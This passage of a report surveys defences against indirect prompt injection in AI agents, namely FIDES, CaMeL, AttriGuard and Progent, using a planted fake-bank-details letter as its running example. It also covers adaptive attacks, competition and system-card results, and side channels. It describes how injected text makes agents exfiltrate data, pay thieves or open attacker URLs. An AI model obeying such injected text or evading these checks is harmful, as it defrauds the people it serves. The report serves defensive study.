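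When the application combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. If the accounts and legal teams may read a contract, and the accounts and sales teams may read an email, only the accounts team may read a summary of the two.

With simple label tracking, the whole conversation would become untrusted as soon as a search returned the planted letter. FIDES avoids this by storing the letter in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can still pass the variable to another tool. For example, it can send the user's three latest emails to a colleague without seeing their text, so instructions in those emails can't affect what it does next.

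If the planner needs information from the letter, it can ask a second model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer limits an attacker to communicating one bit, so a company might accept it as the basis for some actions. But if the question is whether Halden Paper has confirmed its new account by phone, a false "yes" is enough for the thief. The planner can also read the letter directly, but everything it decides afterwards is untrusted.

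Before a consequential call, code combines the label of the decision to use tool $f$ with the labels of its arguments. The strict form of the rule is

$$\ell(f)\sqcup \ell(a_1)\sqcup\dots\sqcup \ell(a_n)=\text{trusted}$$

where $\sqcup$ means combining labels. A company can relax this for some arguments. For a message, it might require the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted but allow text from a web search in the body.

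With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. When Costa and colleagues turned the policy checks off, attacks succeeded against every planner they tested, including FIDES, so hiding text from the planner wasn't enough alone. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with the o1 reasoning model.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading anything

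CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading completely. As Ma and colleagues describe it, one model writes a program from the user's request alone. A second model extracts information from untrusted text but can't call tools. For the supplier payment, the program might be:

```
letter  = search_drive("Halden Paper bank details")
account = extract(letter, "account number")
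pay("Halden Paper", 18400, account)
```

The planted letter can change the value of `account`, but it can't add a fourth line that emails the supplier list to the thief. An interpreter runs the program and records the source of every value. Before the payment, it checks the source of the account number against a policy, which can reject a number that came from an outside letter.

This works best for tasks that Costa and colleagues call data-independent, where one fixed sequence of actions solves the task whatever the documents contain. "Send my three latest emails to a colleague" is one example, but "Do everything on my to-do list" doesn't qualify because the list determines the actions.

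### AttriGuard: what caused the call

Unlike CaMeL, *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets the assistant read outside text and then tests whether that text caused its next tool call. Whenever the assistant proposes a call, AttriGuard reruns the step with the same request and earlier actions but a rewritten version of the outside text. The rewriting turns structured data into prose and changes "you should send the report" to "the text states that the report should be sent". A stricter setting also weakens phrases that present an action as necessary.

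If the second run proposes the same call, the user's request was probably enough to prompt it, so AttriGuard allows the original call. If the second run proposes no call to the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call. If only the arguments differ, a language model decides whether the call still fits the request. MELON, described with the detectors, also compares two runs, but its second run replaces the user's request and keeps the outside text.

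AttriGuard uses language models both to rewrite the text and to judge calls, so it doesn't have the fixed, verifiable rules of a reference monitor. It blocked all the static attacks in AgentDojo on four models. He et al. then gave an attacker who knew the defence 200 attempts at each of 61 scenarios, and the attacker succeeded in 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 with Llama 3.3 70B. Raising the limit to 500 attempts didn't change the Gemini result. The same attacker succeeded in more than half the scenarios on both models against PIGuard, the strongest detector in Nasr et al.'s tests.

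The tests left out tasks in which the user tells the assistant to follow whatever instructions a document contains. He et al. note that their method can't verify whether a document is genuine when the user relies on it for a critical detail. The supplier payment is close to such a case. A rewritten letter would still contain the false account number, so the second run would probably propose the same payment, and AttriGuard would let it through.

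### The account number must come from the supplier register

If $R$ is the company's approved supplier register, the check on the account number described earlier allows a payment only if

$$\text{account} = R(\text{payee})$$

Code can compare the two numbers without tracking labels. If the model copies the number from a letter and that number matches the register, the payment is still correct. In Progent, this check could be one of the fixed rules that a company writes by hand and applies before any rules written for the task. Labels are more useful when there is no list to check against, as when the assistant emails someone new.

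The table shows how each design would likely behave under two attacks. In one, the letter orders the assistant to email the supplier list to the thief. In the other, the letter only gives a false account number.

| Design | Order to email the supplier list | False account number |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, rules written from the request | Blocked, because no rule allows the email | Allowed if the rules accept any account |
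| Progent with a fixed register rule | Blocked | Blocked |
| FIDES | Blocked if the letter has an untrusted label | Blocked if the letter has an untrusted label and the policy covers the account |
| CaMeL | Never in the plan | Blocked if the policy rejects numbers from outside letters |
| AttriGuard | Blocked if the call disappears in the second run | Probably allowed |

A simpler solution is to remove the account number field from the payment tool, so the model can't pass on a false number. The assistant then supplies only the supplier and the amount, and the finance system looks up the account.

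Both versions fail if the assistant can edit the register. An injected instruction could make the assistant change Halden Paper's account there, and the payment would then pass the check. Biba's rule also applies here, since it bars an assistant that has read an outside letter from changing a more trusted record. The register should therefore accept changes only through a process that the assistant can't start or approve.

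### Limits on outgoing links and requests

A tool that only reads web pages can also send data, because the address it requests reaches the site's operator. All the successful adaptive attacks on AttriGuard made the assistant open a particular web page. The attack text only had to mention that the page had more information, and opening it looked like a reasonable step in the user's task. This did no harm in the test, but the same tool would leak data if the assistant put private information in the address.

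FIDES has a confidentiality rule for this. Let $S$ be the people allowed to read the data in a request, and let $C$ be everyone who will see the request. The call may go ahead only if

$$C \subseteq S$$

Anyone can run a website, so for most web addresses $C$ includes people outside the company. If the assistant builds an address from a private email, the check blocks the request, even if the site is on an approved list. The address of a public help page passes the check. An injection may still trigger a request, as Costa and colleagues point out, but the request can't carry data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

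This works only if the labels are right. FIDES normally labels the user's own messages as public, so the rule wouldn't stop the assistant from sending out confidential information that an employee had typed. A company could give these messages a stricter label, but the assistant might then be unable to use them in a web search.

By default, FIDES also applies its policies only to tool calls and treats answers to the user as harmless. EchoLeak sent data out through an image address in an answer, so the default would have missed it. Costa and colleagues note that an application can apply policies to answers too. Progent doesn't address attacks on text output. A company that uses either system still has to deal with external images and links in answers.

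For a web tool, Progent's rules can require an exact address or one that matches a pattern. Requiring an exact address prevents an attacker from adding data to it. A pattern that allows any search term on an approved site is more convenient, but an attacker can use the search term to send out data such as a customer's name.

### What the protection costs

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. Narisetty and colleagues report that its developers found it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% without protection. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Later tests by other teams on different models found much larger reductions in task completion.

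| Defence | Model | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Time per task | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | o3 | 84% | 77% | not given | CaMeL's developers |
| CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 38.0% | 165 s, up from 11 s | He and colleagues |
| CaMeL | Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 37.0% | 105 s, up from 14 s | He and colleagues |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | not given | Ma and colleagues |
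| CaMeL | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | not given | Ma and colleagues |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 67.4% | 32 s, up from 11 s | He and colleagues |
| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 54.4% | 41 s, up from 14 s | He and colleagues |

A strong reasoning model may be better at writing a complete program before seeing any data. But DeepSeek-v4-Flash did better than o3 without protection and completed fewer than half as many tasks with it, so general ability can't be the whole explanation. The teams also used somewhat different sets of tasks. He and colleagues found that CaMeL with Gemini used more than ten times as many input tokens as the unprotected assistant, far more than the developers reported.

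The drop in completed tasks also depends on the kind of task. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini completed 7 of 16 banking tasks with CaMeL and 9 without protection. In travel booking, it completed 2 of 20 with CaMeL and 13 without. A company that wants to protect payments may therefore see a much smaller drop than the averages suggest.

AgentDyn, a benchmark that Li, Wen and colleagues published in 2026, has more open-ended tasks in software development, shopping and daily life. Ma and colleagues report that CaMeL completed none of these tasks on any model they tested. No attacks succeeded either, but the same would be true of an assistant that did nothing.

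Ma and colleagues ran their adaptive attack, AutoDojo, on both benchmarks and tested two other action controls. DRIFT has a language model plan the permitted steps and check whether later actions fit the plan. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive value in it came from untrusted content. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini, except for CaMeL's AgentDyn figures, which come from Li and colleagues. "Completed" is the share of tasks finished when there was no attack.

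| Defence | AgentDojo: completed | AgentDojo: fixed attack | AgentDojo: adaptive attack | AgentDyn: completed | AgentDyn: fixed attack | AgentDyn: adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 46.7% | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 25.0% | 6.6% | 14.8% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 15.2% | 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 18.3% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
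| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 43.3% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

Progent made the assistant only slightly less useful on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it made the assistant nearly useless and added little security. On AgentDyn's daily-life tasks, the assistant completed 5% of the users' requests, while 28.5% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Rules that a language model writes from a vague request can evidently leave out tools the task needs and still permit what the attacker wants.

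ROPE had the best balance of security and completed tasks on AgentDyn. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also developed ROPE, so another team should repeat the comparison.

### Attackers who know about the rules

AutoDojo roughly doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT, which relies on a language model's judgment while the assistant is running. It made little difference against Progent, CaMeL and ROPE on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. Rewording an injection doesn't change which tool it needs or where an account number comes from. Even when the user let a document determine the whole action, the attack succeeded 8.3% of the time against Progent, compared with 54.2% against PIGuard.

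These rates are probably not the highest an attacker could reach. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks on Progent and DRIFT with a cheaper model writing the rules or plans, then measured them with GPT-4o in that role. An attacker who developed them against the GPT-4o configuration might do better. Nasr and colleagues beat most detectors with stronger attacks, but didn't test those attacks on any defence of this type.

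Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent's most obvious weak point, the language model that updates its rules. Their injected text presented the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, so that the model would add it to the permitted actions. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the assistant and to write the rules. They paired eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings with every injection goal, and ran the whole test three times.

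| Setting | Attacks: no defence | Attacks: Progent, standard | Attacks: Progent, adaptive | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: Progent, standard | Tasks completed: Progent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
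| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

On average, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think the polite wording meant for the rule-writing model also made the assistant less likely to obey. The low success rate could therefore be due to either a weak attack or a strong defence. In banking, however, the adaptive attack succeeded in about eight of 216 attempts, compared with four for the standard attack.

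The workspace figures can't be used to judge Progent's security, because the attacks failed there even without it. But Progent halved the number of workspace tasks completed. Across the three settings, task completion under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the protected assistant needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Much of the drop in completion may come from having such a small model write the rules.

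The test is encouraging but limited. Narisetty and colleagues used one weak model and one hand-written attack, and didn't try automated optimisation or an attack that uses only permitted actions. They work for a company that builds this kind of security tool, and the results haven't been peer reviewed. Shi and colleagues had found similarly low rates, between about 0.5% and 4.2%, when they attacked Progent's rule updates with GPT-4o.

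### What action control leaves open

An attacker can do harm through text alone. Suppose the register check blocks the payment to the false account, but the assistant still tells the employee that Halden Paper has changed banks. The employee might then make the payment by hand. Progent, CaMeL and AttriGuard all exclude attacks that only affect what the assistant writes. False documents can also mislead an assistant whose only tool is search, so a company still has to control what enters its document store.

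Some tasks also require untrusted text to determine the action. If a user asks the assistant to read an email and add any meeting request to the calendar, the sender has to be able to influence the calendar. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has worked out in general which of these tasks an application can make safe. Limiting the assistant to one calendar entry at the time given in the email would prevent most harm, but somebody has to write a separate rule for each kind of task.

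Even a correct rule permits some harmful actions. A registered supplier could send an inflated invoice and receive the money in its own approved account. To catch this, the company would need further rules, such as matching each invoice to a purchase order. An attacker could also persuade a shopping assistant to choose the attacker's product from several the user would accept, which Shi and colleagues list as outside Progent's scope.

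Labels can be wrong from the start. If the application labels everything an employee uploads as trusted, the planted letter gets that label too, because a colleague filed it. FIDES and CaMeL would then apply their rules correctly to a wrong label and accept the false account number. The same happens when a user pastes text from a website into a request. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but one forgotten label could then stop a legitimate task.

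A proxy that sees only tool calls and results also can't observe how the model turned a sentence from a letter into a tool-call argument, so it can't reliably label that argument. Narisetty and colleagues consider it an open question whether a company can add full provenance checks to an existing assistant without changing how the assistant handles data internally.

Side channels leak information through the assistant's behaviour instead of through the data it sends. If an outsider can see which of two pages the assistant opens, the choice reveals one bit, even if neither address contains private data. FIDES doesn't prevent these leaks, and its security model leaves out timing and the size of network messages. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working side channels against their own system. These leaks are often slow, since a 20-digit account number would take at least 67 yes-or-no choices,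 but revealing whether a company plans to buy a competitor would take only one.

In many designs, the user decides cases that the rules don't settle. Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of confirmation requests and that attackers can trick them into approving. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, 6% of rule updates needed approval. At that rate, an assistant that made 300 updates a day would need approval 18 times a day, or about 4,500 times in a working year. Perhaps one of those requests would come from an attack, and a person who had correctly approved the previous few thousand would probably approve it too. A company could require approval only for rare changes that someone can verify, such as a new bank account in the supplier register.

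## Attack trials on complete products: competitions and developers' reports

Most of the experiments described so far tested one defence at a time. A company that buys an assistant needs to know how well its model, safeguards and application resist attack together. Some evidence comes from public competitions, in which outsiders attack simulated assistants for prize money. More comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. In the 2026 results, the strongest models resisted nearly all single attempts, but attackers who could try many times succeeded considerably more often.

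### A competition with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), had a similar overall success rate, with over 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attacks, but it also allowed direct injection.

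Each of the 41 scenarios in the newer competition gave an agent an ordinary task and let the attacker write part of something the agent would read, such as an email, a file or a web page. In one scenario, the user asked about urgent emails, and the attacker's marketing email had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Code checked the action, and a language model scored the answer.

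Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with attacks succeeding 8.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 0.5%. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods explain the differences better than general ability does. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time.

Although success rates per attempt were low, participants eventually succeeded in many scenarios. After about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, they had succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the two main rounds. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

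The rates also leave out attacks that worked but were visible to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the requirement for the final answer. Only 24% of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions met that requirement, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times the headline rate. In the supplier payment example, the thief would receive the money even if the assistant then told the employee about the new account, although the employee might have time to recall the payment.

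Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the whole conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. That seems too strong, because the average includes weak attempts by inexperienced participants, and a skilled attacker could do better.

The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters that normally ran alongside their models, so the competition tested models in simulated applications without the detectors a real product might add. Gray Swan has since started a public bounty for attacks on the software that real products put around a model, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its results should better reflect the security of whole products.

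### Replaying the attacks on newer models

Gray Swan keeps successful attacks from its competitions and replays them against newer models. Each result below is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario succeeds. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures, and the others come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September.

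| Model | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | not given |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has different results in the two cards, so the companies probably used different attacks or settings, and Opus 5's 2.0% can't be compared directly with Astra's 8.5%. But Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's rate in the same card, while Opus 5's was a tenth, which suggests that Opus 5 resisted this kind of attack better.

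A replayed attack is a static test, even if a person wrote it by trial and error against a live model. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and replayed them against every model. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But the 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Most of the collection came from attacks on weaker models, so a strong model could score well partly because few of the attacks had worked on a strong model before. If the 2026 collections have a similar mix, Opus 5's 2.0% is evidence of good resistance to known attacks, but much weaker evidence of resistance to an attacker who spends a month on Opus 5 itself.

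OpenAI also tested Astra with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. The success rate of indirect injections fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, and direct attacks almost never worked. However, OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks in training, so Astra may have learned to resist that attacker in particular. The improvement on Gray Swan's attacks was smaller, although the two tests count success differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the figures for Sol are rates in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in production, and the same applies to the figures for Astra.

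### What the added safeguards contributed

Anthropic has published results from attack trials on agents that use a browser or a computer's graphical interface, both with and without added safeguards. The difference between the two sets of results is a direct estimate of how much the safeguards contribute.

Anthropic tested its Claude for Chrome extension with the original safeguards and with an improved set. The attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. The figures for later models come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, an earlier VentureBeat report on Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

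| Application and model | What the rate counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome extension, Sonnet 4.5, original safeguards | Successful attempts | 13.8% | 10.8% | 22% |
| Chrome extension, Sonnet 4.5, improved safeguards | Successful attempts | 13.8% | 1.9% | 86% |
| Chrome extension, Opus 4.5, original safeguards | Successful attempts | 8.0% | 7.6% | 5% |
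| Chrome extension, Opus 4.5, improved safeguards | Successful attempts | 8.0% | 1.4% | 83% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.6, with extended thinking | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | 27% |
| Browser use, Opus 4.8, with extended thinking | Successful attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% | 98% |
| Browser use, Opus 5, with extended thinking | Successful attempts | 3.7% | 0% | 100% |

The original safeguards for the Chrome extension did very little, but the improved ones stopped most attacks. A vendor's statement that its product has safeguards therefore means little without a measurement like this. A company would also need to know how many ordinary tasks the safeguards block, since the best detectors in the published experiments often stopped harmless work.

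The result for Opus 4.6 is much less impressive, probably in part because the attacker had 200 attempts and needed only one success. The two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios. In that case, the safeguards changed the outcome in only three of them, and the estimate is very rough.

Opus 5's zero failures came from 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of thumb used earlier for false alarms, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% if the scenarios are independent. Real attackers also choose their scenarios deliberately rather than at random. Zenity Labs reported its successful injection against the Chrome extension in August, a month after Anthropic published the card, though the extension may have been running a different model.

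The choice of model affected attack success as much as safeguards did. Anthropic found that, without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, both with extended thinking. Gray Swan's attacks, also tested without safeguards, succeeded less often against Mythos 5 (2.6%) than against Sonnet 5 (5.9%). A company that switches models should therefore repeat its tests in its own application, since a model that ranks well on one benchmark may not do so elsewhere.

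In a related comparison, OpenAI tested Astra's default confirmation policy, which sets out when it should stop and ask for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The test used difficult office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. These weren't specifically injection attacks, but some of the failures were the same, including unauthorised payments.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
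|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy helped Sol a great deal and Astra only slightly, probably because Astra was already more careful. The policy is only an instruction, so the model can still proceed without asking. A hold built into the payment tool would apply whether or not the model asked.

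### What repeated attempts reveal

The 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5, mentioned earlier, show the effect of repetition most clearly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, whereas Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to coding environments. The setting is therefore uncertain, but the calculation below doesn't depend on it.

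The success rate rose more slowly than it would have if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. One explanation is that success was concentrated in some scenarios. Suppose the attacks can work in only a share $s$ of scenarios, where each attempt has the same chance $p$, and never work in the rest. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is then

$$P(k) = s\left(1-(1-p)^k\right)$$

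Setting $s = 0.63$ and $p = 0.075$ reproduces all three measurements closely.

| Attempts | Measured | Same chance in every scenario | 63% of scenarios vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

Three measurements can't prove that this model is right. The other 37% of scenarios might be very hard to attack rather than safe, in which case a thousand attempts could succeed against some of them. The attacker's attempts may also have resembled each other, so that if one failed, the next was likely to fail too. Under any of these explanations, an average over scenarios can mislead a particular company. If its assistant resembles the vulnerable scenarios, where the risk per attempt is 7.5%, at least one of a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed, whereas all hundred might fail if it resembles the others.

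The success rate for a single attempt therefore understates the risk to a company that an attacker can email repeatedly. It also understates the total harm when an attacker tries many companies once each. At 4.7%, an attacker who sends one email to each of 1,000 similar companies can expect about 47 successes.

In the Gray Swan competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants evidently didn't run out of attacks that worked, even against the strongest models. A single attempt succeeds much less often against newer models, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of success. Schneier on Security gives Opus 5's rate as 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for fifteen.

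### Google's layers in Workspace

Google has described its defences for Workspace, its email and office software, in more detail than most developers, but without giving attack success rates. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated attackers, outside researchers who receive rewards, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack and record it in a catalogue. A program then generates variants of the attack, which Google uses to train and test its defences.

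Google trains Gemini, the model in Workspace, on these examples to ignore instructions in documents. Outside the model, it looks for attacks with trained detectors and prompted language models. Fixed rules clean up web addresses, restrict how the assistant combines tools, and require the user to confirm some actions. A central policy engine holds the rules, so Google can change them faster than it can retrain a model. This lets Google block a newly reported attack by searching for a pattern in the text. Such a block is useful for a day or two, but attackers can easily avoid it by rewording the attack.

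Google measures a defence by running simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with the defence on and then off. This is the right comparison for deciding whether a layer is worth using. But all the attacks, even those held back from training, are variants of ones Google already knows, so a good result may not carry over to a new kind of attack. Gavish reports that training made attacks on Gemini less successful without reducing the model's efficiency, but gives no numbers, so customers can't tell whether the improvement was large.

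### Test attackers and real attackers

Developers run many of these tests on their own products and choose the scenarios, the attackers and the figures they publish. The number of attempts allowed ranges from one to 200. Gray Swan's involvement makes some results more independent, but the company works with the developers whose models it tests. An outside team that chose its own scenarios and attacked the normal product, with its safeguards on, would provide stronger evidence.

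Competition attackers also differ from those seen in practice. They are motivated, and a few skilled ones account for a disproportionate share of successes, whereas most injections on public web pages are crude copies of a few templates. The competition rates therefore probably overstate the danger from an ordinary web page. They are more relevant to attacks by a criminal who targets a particular accounts department and can keep sending it letters.

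### Whether developers expect a solution

Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", which The Decoder dates to December 2025. The Astra card, nine months later, calls the model OpenAI's most robust to date against prompt injection. This claim of progress is compatible with the earlier statement. Gavish similarly describes indirect injection as a problem Google has to keep working on rather than solve once.

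The Decoder is more optimistic about Opus 5, suggesting that it may have solved the problem for browsers. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, a large improvement on earlier models. If that result holds up against outside attackers, many companies could reasonably accept the remaining risk for routine browsing. But the model still failed 3.7% of the time in the browser test without its safeguards, so the result depends on those safeguards staying in place and continuing to work against attackers who have studied them.
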